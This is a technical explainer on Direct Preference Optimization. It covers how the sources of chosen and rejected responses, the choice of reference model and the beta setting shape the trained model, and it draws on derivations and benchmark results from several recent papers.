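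Olmo 3 found that stronger models don't always produce better preference data. When its developers updated the judged pipeline for their instruct model with stronger models and a newer GPT judge, the average score was 55.4, no better than the 55.5 from the older OLMo 2 pairs. They suspected that nearly all the answers were now good, which left little contrast between chosen and rejected. Always including answers from weak models raised the average to 56.3, and also using the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one raised it to 57.4. Pairs with Qwen3 32B's answer as chosen and Qwen3 0.6B's as rejected, with no judge, gave 57.6, and combining these with the judged pairs gave 60.4.

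The released preference set for Olmo 3 Instruct therefore mixes judged pairs, unjudged pairs and synthetic multi-turn conversations, with about 260,000 prompts in total. Because both judges and larger models tend to favour longer answers, the developers also limited the length difference between chosen and rejected responses to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data. This lowered benchmark performance somewhat after DPO, mainly in mathematics, but it made the answers more concise and led to a better model after the later reinforcement learning.

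## How the sources of the responses shape the trained model

Changing the preference data can move a model's scores by several points, even when the loss stays the same. Working out which model DPO would produce with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network helps explain why. That model depends on whether the chosen and rejected responses come from two separate sources or from one.

### Two separate sources

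*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) solves the case of two sources. For each prompt, one source writes the chosen response and the other independently writes the rejected one, as when a 3B model writes every chosen response and a 1.5B model writes every rejected one. Let $\pi_w(y)$ and $\pi_l(y)$ be the probabilities that the chosen and rejected sources, respectively, write response $y$.

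Take any two responses, $a$ and $b$. They meet in the data with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected with probability $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$, and the other way round with probability $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. Among the pairs that contain both, the share with $a$ chosen is

$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)+\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}\right)$$

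DPO predicts this share as $\sigma(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b))$, and its loss on these pairs is lowest when the prediction is exact. Setting every implicit reward $\hat r(y)$ to $\log\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}$, plus any constant, makes all the predictions exact at once. Since $\hat r(y)$ is $\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$, the best model is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

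In effect, the reward for a response is how much more often the chosen source writes it than the rejected source does. A response's quality affects its reward only through that ratio.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and $\beta = 1$. The table compares two rejected sources, with the same reference model and chosen source for both.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
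| Chosen source | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Trained model, if the reference model writes the rejected responses | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Another rejected source | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Trained model, if that source writes the rejected responses | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.06 |

When the reference model writes the rejected responses, its probabilities cancel out of the formula and the trained model matches the chosen source. With the other rejected source, the ratios are 2, 3 and 0.625. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 1.0, 0.9 and 0.125, which rescale to the last row. C is the most likely response in the first case and the least likely in the second, although the chosen responses are the same. This is because C makes up half of the chosen responses but an even larger share of the rejected ones.

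A typical $\beta$ is nearer 0.1, which raises the ratios to the tenth power. The model then writes C more than 99.9% of the time with the first rejected source, and B 97% of the time with the second. Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. This holds in the $\beta = 1$ example, where the model copies the chosen source. At a lower $\beta$, the ideal model concentrates on whatever distinguishes the chosen source from the rejected one, so it can surpass the average chosen response. The gains from pairs written by two weak models are also evidence against a strict limit.

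The same amplification applies to style. If the two writers in the earlier example differ only in how often they use bullet points (80% of answers against 30%), the formula multiplies the reference model's odds of using bullet points by 9.3 at $\beta = 1$ and by about five billion at $\beta = 0.1$. Real training stops long before the odds change that much, but the earlier experiment on section headings showed a shift in the same direction.

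A worse rejected source does not always change the trained model. Suppose the second rejected source in the table starts writing gibberish half the time. Its probabilities for A, B and C all halve, so the ratios of chosen to rejected probability all double, and rescaling removes the difference. Pan and colleagues use this kind of case to explain why the quality of rejected responses may matter little, since two rejected sources lead to similar models if they differ only in responses the chosen source hardly ever writes. The rejected source matters a great deal when it often writes the same things as the chosen source.

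### One pool and a judge

This result is consistent with the standard theory of DPO, in which the ideal model depends on the reward and the reference model but not on who wrote the responses. The standard theory assumes that the pairs are formed differently: both responses are drawn from the same distribution $\mu$, and a labeller then chooses between them according to the Bradley–Terry model with reward $r$. Responses $a$ and $b$ are paired with a frequency proportional to $\mu(a)\mu(b)$, but the labeller picks $a$ over $b$ with probability $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$, which does not depend on $\mu$. The best implicit reward is therefore $r$ itself, which gives the optimum derived earlier.

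The two-source formula does not apply here because the chosen and rejected responses are no longer independent. If the chosen response is mediocre, the rejected one was probably worse. Suppose a pool produces three responses equally often, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta = 1$. The correct optimum multiplies the odds of the best response against the worst by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Using the overall frequencies of chosen and rejected responses in the two-source formula gives about 5.7 instead.

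Chosen and rejected responses can reasonably be treated as independent when they come from a larger and a smaller model, or from a teacher and a student, and each model writes without seeing the other's answer. In the original RLHF data, both responses come from the same pool and a noisy judge chooses between them. Many datasets fit neither description. For example, pairing the best and worst of five samples makes the two responses dependent and removes the noise from the label.

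Even when all responses come from one pool and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the pool affects the trained model unless the network can represent the true reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when the network cannot, DPO finds the closest reward it can represent, giving more weight to pairs that occur more often. In the paper's example, three responses have rewards 1, 2 and 0, and a model with one parameter $\theta$ gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising the first response's probability therefore lowers the second's relative to the third's.

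With equal starting probabilities and $\beta = 1$, DPO sets $\theta$ to about 1 if nearly all the pairs compare the first response with the third. The probabilities become 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so the second response, which is the best, is now the least likely, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.85. If nearly all the pairs compare the second response with the third, $\theta$ goes to about −2 and the probability of the best response rises to 0.87. Both datasets have accurate labels and differ only in which comparisons they contain. Language models have billions of parameters, but the number of possible responses is far larger, so some version of this constraint always applies. The example does not show how large the effect is in practice.

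The labels may also fail to follow the Bradley–Terry model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that at DPO's optimum, each response's average win rate against the pool equals the rate that the implicit rewards predict. If the labels follow Bradley–Terry, the true rewards meet this condition for every pool. But suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, all equally strongly. No set of rewards can reproduce those preferences, so the learned ranking depends on which responses are in the pool. A ranks highest if the pool is mostly B, and B ranks highest if it is mostly C.

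IPO's result depends on the pool even when the labels follow Bradley–Terry. In the earlier notation, its optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(p(y)/\tau)$, where $p(y)$ is the average probability that $y$ beats a response from the pool. Suppose the rewards are again 0, 1 and 2, and $\tau = 0.1$. If 80% of the pool is the worst response and the other two have 10% each, IPO multiplies the odds of the best response against the second-best by 5.3. If 80% is the best response and the other two have 10% each, it multiplies them by 9.3. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, for certain kinds of preferences, a pool with more of the better responses makes IPO's result more concentrated.

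They also study what happens when the trained model writes responses for the next round. In their example, each of three responses beats the next in a circle with probability $0.5 + a$, and the fixed reference model gives all three equal probability. A share $\lambda$ of the response pool comes from the current model. With DPO, the trained model cycles from round to round instead of settling once $a\lambda/\beta$ reaches about 0.43. At $\beta = 0.1$ and 60–40 preferences, that means about 43% of the responses come from the current model. The calculation assumes that every round reaches its exact optimum, which real training does not do, so 43% is not a safe limit in practice.

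### Responses that appear in no pair

Neither formula covers a response that is missing from the data. In the two-source case, its ratio is zero divided by zero. Pan and colleagues address this with a coverage theorem. If a high-reward response never appears in the preference data, a step of gradient descent on the DPO loss leaves its probability unchanged, so DPO cannot directly make an excellent answer more likely if no source wrote it. If the response does appear, its probability rises when its actual win rate against its rivals is higher than the current model predicts, and falls when it is lower.

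The proof treats the model as a table in which each response has its own adjustable entry. The probabilities must still add up to one, so an unseen response's probability can change even when its entry does not. Suppose the chosen response has probability 0.1, the rejected one 0.4, and all unseen responses together 0.5. A step that raises the chosen response's log-odds entry by 0.5 and lowers the rejected one's by 0.5 leaves the unseen entries unchanged. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.18, 0.27 and 0.55. The unseen responses gained probability because the rejected response lost more than the chosen one gained.

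A neural network departs much further from the theorem because the same parameters determine the probabilities of all its responses. Training on one answer therefore changes the probability of others with similar wording, format or reasoning, including answers to prompts outside the dataset. Preference training would be of little use otherwise, since users rarely ask the exact questions in the data. The theorem is best understood as describing where the training signal comes from. A network may still learn from related responses how to behave in cases the data doesn't cover, but the data provides no check on whether it has generalised in the right direction.

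### Varying one side of the pair at a time

Pan and colleagues tested how much the chosen and rejected responses each matter, starting from Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter supervised checkpoint. They collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them by reward-model score. They then trained with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ on different combinations of chosen and rejected responses, averaging three runs of each. The table gives the mean reward-model scores of the chosen and rejected responses, along with results on AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled win rate), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems).

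| Chosen / rejected | Mean scores | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised checkpoint | – | 12.7 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Best / worst | −0.93 / −8.54 | 36.5 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best / low | −0.93 / −4.90 | 34.5 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best / medium | −0.93 / −4.18 | 34.2 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best / high | −0.93 / −3.22 | 33.6 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| High / worst | −3.22 / −8.54 | 30.9 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
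| Medium / worst | −4.18 / −8.54 | 26.7 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| Low / worst | −4.90 / −8.54 | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

Changing the chosen response moved the AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points when the worst response was always rejected, while changing the rejected response moved it by at most 2.9 points when the best response was always chosen. The rejected responses covered a wider range of reward scores, so the difference is even larger per unit of reward score, with the chosen side having about five times the effect.

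The other benchmarks give weaker support. On GSM8K, varying the chosen response and varying the rejected response each changed the score by 1.8 points. Best-over-worst pairs also beat best-over-high pairs on all five benchmarks in the study, so the rejected response had some influence. A smaller experiment on 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a set of human-written conversations, showed a similar pattern on AlpacaEval. Scores ranged from 19.2 to 20.9 when the rejected response varied and from 15.2 to 20.9 when the chosen one did. Every model trained on that dataset scored below the supervised checkpoint on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

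Improving the chosen response also widens its gap over the rejected one, so Pan and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. They first compared two datasets that both had a gap of about 3.5 points, but whose chosen responses averaged −2.98 and −5.15. Training on the dataset with the better chosen responses gave an AlpacaEval score of 33.0, against 24.3 for the other. In a similar comparison at a gap of about 1.4, the scores were 28.4 and 21.3. To test the effect of the gap, they then changed only the rejected responses. Widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the score by 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised it by 0.8.

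A very wide gap could also make training less effective. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) points out that once a model separates two responses by a large margin, their weight in the gradient approaches zero, so a better rejected response can be more informative. But wider gaps helped slightly in Pan and colleagues' tests, so their results give no sign that this problem was important over two epochs of training.

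They also replaced some pairs with ones containing the supervised checkpoint's answers. When the chosen responses were good, doing this for 10% of prompts raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4, and 20% gave 39.2. The 4.9-point gain was larger than any they got by changing the quality of the rejected response. The TruthfulQA score fell from 58.6 to 56.7.

With poorer chosen responses, the reported rise was only from 25.8 to 27.7. The baseline appears to be mismatched, because its scores come from the low-over-worst run but the average listed for its chosen responses comes from medium-over-worst. That run scored 26.7, so the gain may have been only one point. Some of the improvement could also come from better chosen responses. The main text describes the new answers as rejected responses, but in the published algorithm the best of eight samples becomes the chosen response whenever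 it outscores the existing one.

### When the model writes its own rejected responses

Pan and colleagues also analyse an online version of DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current model writes a new rejected response at every step. The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

$$-\beta\,w\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big],\qquad w=\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w)\big)$$

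At the start, $w$ is one half for every pair. The rejected term then averages to zero, because

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y) = \nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The remaining term is the gradient of ordinary supervised training on the chosen responses, multiplied by $\beta/2$. A more precise calculation, which replaces $w$ with a linear approximation, adds a small penalty for moving away from the reference model. The approximation is accurate only while implicit rewards are small. When the chosen response's implicit reward is 0.5 higher than the rejected response's, $w$ is 0.378 and the approximation gives 0.375, but when the difference is 3, $w$ is 0.047 and the approximation gives −0.25.

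The two-source formula shows where this process would end. Replacing $\pi_l$ with the trained model itself and solving gives

$$\pi_\theta(y)\;\propto\;\pi_w(y)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}}$$

In the earlier three-response example, refreshing the rejected responses with samples from the current model at $\beta = 0.1$ gives probabilities of 0.22, 0.31 and 0.47, close to the chosen source's 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. When the rejected responses were stored samples from the reference model, the same $\beta$ raised C's probability above 99.9%. Refreshing makes DPO close to imitation because the pressure to change the model disappears as its answers come to resemble the chosen ones, whereas stored responses keep pushing it in the original direction.

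In the experiments, online DPO and further supervised training on the same chosen responses did perform similarly. On UltraFeedback they scored 37.6 and 35.8 on AlpacaEval, 58.0 and 57.1 on TruthfulQA, and 79.7 and 79.5 on GSM8K. Online DPO was ahead in nine of the ten comparisons across the two datasets, usually by less than a point. Training on stored best-over-worst pairs, with the same chosen responses, scored slightly lower than online DPO on AlpacaEval (36.5) but higher on TruthfulQA (62.2) and IFEval (77.4 against 74.5), so the model apparently learned something from the stored rejected responses that it did not learn from its own.

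In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined this difference on programming problems. They first trained Qwen 2.5 students on GPT-4o's solutions, then ran DPO on new problems with GPT-4o's solution as the chosen response. Every chosen program passed its tests and every rejected one failed at least one, so the datasets did not differ in correctness. The scores below are the percentage of the 14-billion-parameter student's sampled programs that passed on 5,000 held-out problems.

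| Training after the first supervised stage | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2 |
| More supervised training on the chosen responses | 60.9 |
| DPO, rejected responses from the student itself | 58.2 |
| DPO, from the student's original instruct checkpoint | 59.6 |
| DPO, from Qwen 2.5 3B | 62.6 |
| DPO, from Llama 3.2 1B | 63.3 |
| DPO, gibberish of the same length | 60.9 |

Using the student's own failures as rejected responses made it worse than no further training, while using failures from a model with a fourteenth of its parameters gave the best result. Gibberish rejected responses gave the same result as supervised training, as one would expect if rejected responses unlike any real answer carry no information. Failures from every smaller model also gave better results than the student's own for 7B, 32B and 72B students. The 72B student scored 65.1 with its own failures, about the same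 as the 65.0 it reached with more supervised training, and 67.5 with a 7B model's failures.

Much of the benefit did not depend on pairing each failed program with its own problem. When Cai and colleagues attached the 3B model's failed programs to different problems, the 14B student still scored 62.0. When they shuffled the words and symbols in those programs so that the code no longer ran, the student scored 61.7. It was apparently learning to avoid general features of weak code, which a table with a separate entry for each response could not do.

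They argue that the harm occurs because a good student's mistakes are too similar to correct answers. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, a weak student might get the essential step wrong and write `min(xs)` instead of `max(xs)`. A stronger student might write `max(0, max(xs))`, which fails only when every number is negative. Lowering the probability of that program also lowers the probability of the correct `max(xs)` inside it.

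Cai and colleagues tested this by sampling eight failed programs per problem from one model and selecting those that were either less or more probable under the reference model. They matched the two selections on length and on the fraction of tests passed. With a 1.5B model as the source, the less probable failures led to a score of 63.1 and the more probable ones to 61.9. Because both selections came from the same model, this is better evidence than the comparison between models, which also differ in style.

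These results are hard to reconcile with the improvement that Pan and colleagues found from adding on-policy answers. When Cai and colleagues replaced a quarter of Llama 1B's failures with failures from the original instruct checkpoint, the score fell from 63.3 to 62.7, and kept falling as the share grew. But Pan and colleagues used the best of eight answers to open-ended prompts, where no test separates right from wrong, and some of those answers may have become chosen responses. Also, the student in the programming experiments had already trained on the teacher's solutions, so its errors were probably closer to the chosen responses. Nobody has tested both kinds of pair on both kinds of task, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown.

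### How the rejected response can dominate the loss

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, argue that rejected responses have too much influence on DPO. The loss depends on the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected response's probability. Lowering the rejected probability toward zero increases this ratio without limit, while raising the chosen probability has a limited effect because it cannot exceed one.

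Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, and compare two trained models at $\beta = 0.1$:

| | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses | DPO loss | Bounded-DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Model 1 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.799 | 0.517 | 0.694 |
| Model 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.653 | 0.653 |

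DPO gives Model 1 the lower loss even though the model has halved the probability of the chosen response and moved most of its probability to responses that nobody compared.

Cho and colleagues' Bounded-DPO replaces the trained model's probability for the rejected response with a mixture, $\lambda\pi_\theta(y_l) + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, as in the table, the mixture cannot fall below half the reference probability. Lowering the rejected response's probability from its reference value to zero therefore only halves the mixture, and any further improvement in the loss has to come from the chosen response. Cho and colleagues prove that if the loss on a single pair falls at every step, the chosen response keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its original probability.

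In a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs, DPO lowered the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses, so other responses must have become more probable. Bounded-DPO raised the chosen response's probability. The usual remedy, adding a supervised loss on the chosen response, also raised its probability but moved the model much further from the reference.

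One hundred epochs is far more than normal, so this run shows what the loss permits more than what typically happens in training. In the paper's ordinary training runs on UltraFeedback, Bounded-DPO scored 27.2 on IFEval against DPO's 25.3 with the 0.5B model, and 74.3 against 72.7 with a 7B model. After the small model was trained on a reasoning dataset, Bounded-DPO scored 30.0 on GSM8K and DPO scored 27.5. Bounded-DPO scored higher in all three comparisons, but each result comes from a single run. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so a score near 20% has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

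The two 2025 papers seem to disagree about whether rejected responses matter because they measured different things. Pan and colleagues varied the reward-model rating of the rejected responses and found little effect on chat benchmarks. Cho and colleagues varied how strongly the loss could lower the probability of those responses. A rejected response can affect training a lot even if its quality rating matters little, since DPO lowers the probability of a mediocre answer by the same mechanism as a terrible one.

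Pan and colleagues' conclusion is most reliable when, as in their experiments, the run is short, the chosen responses are well above the starting checkpoint's level, and the rejected responses are clearly different from the chosen ones. Developers who can improve only one side of such a dataset should improve the chosen side. The concern about rejected responses is more serious when training repeats the same pairs many times, or when the two responses share so much text that lowering the probability of one also lowers that of the other. When a fixed teacher already supplies all the chosen responses, as in the programming experiments, the source of the rejected ones can determine whether DPO improves or damages the model.

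## Choosing the reference model

For each pair, the reference model contributes one number to the DPO loss, the difference between the log-probabilities it gives the two responses:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} = \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

If $\Delta_\theta$ is the same difference under the model in training, the loss is $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes the reference model's contribution as a constant offset for each pair. The choice of reference model therefore sets the difference that the trained model has to exceed on each pair. In the egg example, $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is −14 and $\Delta_\theta$ is −9, so the trained model exceeds it by 5.

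### DPO's rule

As noted earlier, Rafailov and colleagues recommend the checkpoint that produced the pairs as the reference model. Their fallback, when that checkpoint is unavailable, is to narrow the gap to it by fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y_w}\big[\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

Their own experiments included an exact fit with the rule, an approximate fit, and the fallback. For film reviews, they trained a GPT-2 checkpoint and used a sentiment classifier to label pairs of its outputs. For summarization, the human labels compared summaries from a different supervised model, trained in a similar way, so the reference model only approximated the model that wrote the summaries. For dialogue, they used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, whose 170,000 conversations each end with two responses from a large, unidentified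 language model. No supervised checkpoint was available, so they fine-tuned the pretrained base Pythia-2.8B on the chosen responses, called the result Preferred-FT, and used it as both the starting checkpoint and the reference model.

The experiment also compared DPO with Preferred-FT itself, and measured win rates against the chosen responses in the test set. DPO was the only computationally efficient method to beat those responses. It did about as well as generating 128 answers from Preferred-FT and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. This shows that DPO added something to imitation of the chosen responses, but not that Preferred-FT was a good reference model, because the experiment included no other reference model.

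### The argument for training on the chosen responses

The fallback assumes, first, that the pairs should be probable under the reference model. This matters in practice because the KL penalty keeps the trained model near the reference model, so the most useful labels are those on answers the reference model might write. If the reference model answers the egg question in one sentence and every pair compares two long essays, the labels contain little information about one-sentence answers. The loss itself doesn't require probable pairs. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO can express any reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry model relative to any given reference model.

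It also assumes that public pairs come from other models. This is true of Anthropic's dialogues and mostly true of UltraFeedback, but not of regenerated pairs such as Lab A's. The starting checkpoint wrote every response in those pairs and can serve as the reference model.

The last assumption, that training on the chosen responses closes the gap, is the weakest. Fine-tuning uses only the chosen response in each pair, so the rejected responses become more probable only to the extent that they resemble the chosen ones. When one model wrote both, as in Anthropic's data, they probably share much of their style, and the gap may narrow for both. When a 3B model wrote every chosen response and a 1.5B model wrote every rejected one, fine-tuning moves the reference model only towards the 3B model.

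### Using the chosen responses twice

The fallback also uses the chosen responses twice, once for imitation and once in the pairs. The two-source formula from Pan and colleagues shows the effect. Replacing $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with $\pi_w$ gives

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_w(y)$$

The table uses the earlier three-response example with $\beta = 1$.

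| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer of the rejected responses | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Chosen source | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Trained model, with the rejected writer as reference model | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Trained model, with the chosen source as reference model | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.77 |

When the chosen source is the reference model, training counts the data's preference for C twice. The model moves past that source in the same direction, and C rises to 0.77.

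DPO would also produce the last row with the rejected writer as the reference model and a lower $\beta$, chosen so that $1/\beta$ rises by one. This would lower a $\beta$ of 1 to 0.5, but it would lower a more typical value of 0.1 only to 0.091, a difference too small to matter in most experiments.

The effect is similarly limited when both responses come from one pool, as in Anthropic's data. In the earlier pool of three equally common responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the best makes up 47% of chosen responses and the worst 20%. A Preferred-FT model that fit these chosen responses perfectly would therefore favour the best over the worst by 2.4 to 1, and DPO would multiply those odds by its own factor. At $\beta = 1$, starting from Preferred-FT raises the final odds from 7.4 to 17.6, but at $\beta = 0.1$ DPO's own factor is nearly 500 million.

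A second consequence doesn't depend on $\beta$. Preferred-FT is defined to give the chosen responses the highest average log-probability its network can reach, so if fine-tuning reached that maximum, any later change could only lower it. In the table, DPO lowers the average log-probability of the chosen source's responses by 0.21 when it starts from that source, and raises it by 0.27 when it starts from the rejected writer. Real fine-tuning stops short of the maximum, but the more closely it fits the chosen responses, the more DPO has to rely on lowering the log-probability of the rejected ones.

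### How strongly the reference model should constrain training

Since $\beta$ determines how closely the trained model must stay to its reference model, a badly chosen $\beta$ can make a reasonable reference model, or DPO itself, look poor. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) varied $\beta$ for two 7-billion-parameter supervised checkpoints: Zephyr's Mistral checkpoint and Tulu 2, which comes from Llama 2. They trained each checkpoint on UltraFeedback for three epochs, with the original checkpoint as the reference model. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last column gives the share of validation pairs in which the Mistral model gave the chosen response the higher probability.

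| $\beta$ | Mistral | Tulu 2 | Mistral: chosen response more probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate | 70.4% |

Zephyr and Tulu 2 both originally used a $\beta$ of 0.1, which was too high for either model here. The best values were close to ones that failed. Tulu 2 scored highest at 0.02, fell below its starting score at 0.01 and produced degenerate output at 0.005. The top two Mistral scores are too close to separate, and choosing $\beta$ on the same benchmark that supplies the final score slightly inflates the best result. Even so, using a single value from another paper could lower DPO's score by two points or make the run fail.

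At $\beta = 0.005$, the Mistral model ranked far more pairs correctly than at 0.01 but wrote worse answers. Liu, Liu and Cohan found that a weak constraint allowed extreme changes to a few tokens. Among common tokens, the end-of-response marker lost the most probability, and the models wrote longer answers. A log-probability change of −10 makes a token about 22,000 times less likely, and a penalty on the probability of a whole response does little to prevent such a change in a single token.

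The sweep also reversed ORPO's slight lead over Zephyr in Hong and colleagues' results. On the length-controlled measure, the ORPO model scored 14.7 and the original Zephyr 13.42. In the sweep, DPO scored 14.03 with $\beta = 0.1$, still behind ORPO, but 16.25 with $\beta = 0.01$. This removes the evidence for ORPO's lead, but it doesn't establish that DPO is the better method, because ORPO's score came from its public leaderboard entry, without a matching search over its settings.

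### A stronger model as the reference model

DPO's rule bases the reference model on the pairs or the starting checkpoint, but the loss can be computed with any model that can assign probabilities to the responses. Liu, Liu and Cohan replaced the usual reference models with two stronger ones, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, whose own AlpacaEval 2 scores were 20.55 and 34.40. The table gives the best score for each pairing.

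| Model in training | Itself as reference model | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

The Mistral model gained four points with the Mistral reference model and lost almost one with the much stronger Llama. Tulu 2 gained 0.7 points with Llama. With the Mistral reference model, it ended below its starting score and degenerated at every $\beta$ of 0.1 or lower. Liu, Liu and Cohan conclude that a stronger reference model helps only when it is similar to the model in training, perhaps because the two share an architecture or pretraining data. Four pairings are too few to establish this, though they suggest it, and Tulu 2's gain was small. Llama and Tulu 2 have different tokenizers, so a reference model can help without sharing a tokenizer with the model in training.

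The best $\beta$ in both successful pairings was 1.0, up to a hundred times higher than before. When a model starts as its own reference model, $\Delta_\theta$ and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are equal, and every pair initially has the same weight. With a different reference model, the two differ from the first step. A large $\beta$ then concentrates training on pairs where $\Delta_\theta$ is smaller than $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so the model learns from the reference model's probabilities as well as from the labels.

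The Mistral result fits this account, since the trained model scored within 0.3 points of its reference model. The trained model presumably gained some of the benefit of the instruct checkpoint's undisclosed training. A comparison that uses this reference model for one loss and the supervised checkpoint for another therefore also changes the information available to each.

### Training the reference model on the same pairs

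A developer can get a stronger reference model without outside help by running preference training twice. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, first train the starting checkpoint with DPO or SimPO. They then return to the starting checkpoint and train it with DPO on the same pairs, using the first trained model as the reference. They tuned $\beta$ and the learning rate separately for each method. The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

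| Starting checkpoint | DPO | Second run, DPO model as reference | SimPO | Second run, SimPO model as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, supervised | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, supervised | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

All eight second runs improved on the first, by 2.5 points on average. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain, because two epochs of ordinary DPO scored lower than the second runs: 11.0 against 12.5 when starting from the supervised Llama checkpoint, and 35.2 against 39.3 when starting from Llama Instruct.

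The standard theory doesn't explain it either. If each run reached its ideal model, the first would multiply the starting probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta_1)$ and the second would multiply the result by $\exp(r/\beta_2)$. Together they would be equivalent to a single run with $1/\beta = 1/\beta_1 + 1/\beta_2$. For the supervised Qwen checkpoint, the best values of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ were 0.005 and 0.2, which combine to 0.0049, so in theory the second run should have made almost no difference.

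*Pre-DPO* instead attributes the improvement to how the reference model weights the pairs during training. A pair's weight is $\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}-\Delta_\theta)\big)$, which in ordinary DPO starts at 0.5 for every pair. Suppose the first run increased the chosen response's lead by 20 on one pair and reduced it by 20 on another. With $\beta = 0.05$, the second run starts with weights of 0.73 and 0.27 for these pairs, so it concentrates on the pairs that the first run learned.

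If this account is right, a reference model should work best on pairs it has already trained on. *Pre-DPO* tested this by splitting UltraFeedback in half and training a separate reference model on each half. On the first half, the score was 13.9 with the matching reference model and 12.9 with the other. On the second, the scores were 14.1 and 13.8, compared with 13.9 for ordinary DPO. These differences are in the expected direction but too small to confirm the explanation. A year earlier, Liu, Liu and Cohan tried the same two-stage procedure on their Mistral model, and it raised the score only from 16.24 to 16.75.

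### Updating the reference model during training

The reference model can also change during training. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024), an earlier paper by Gorbatovski and colleagues, introduced trust-region DPO (TR-DPO). Its hard update replaces the reference model with the current model after a set number of steps, while its soft update blends a fraction of the current model's parameters into the reference model.

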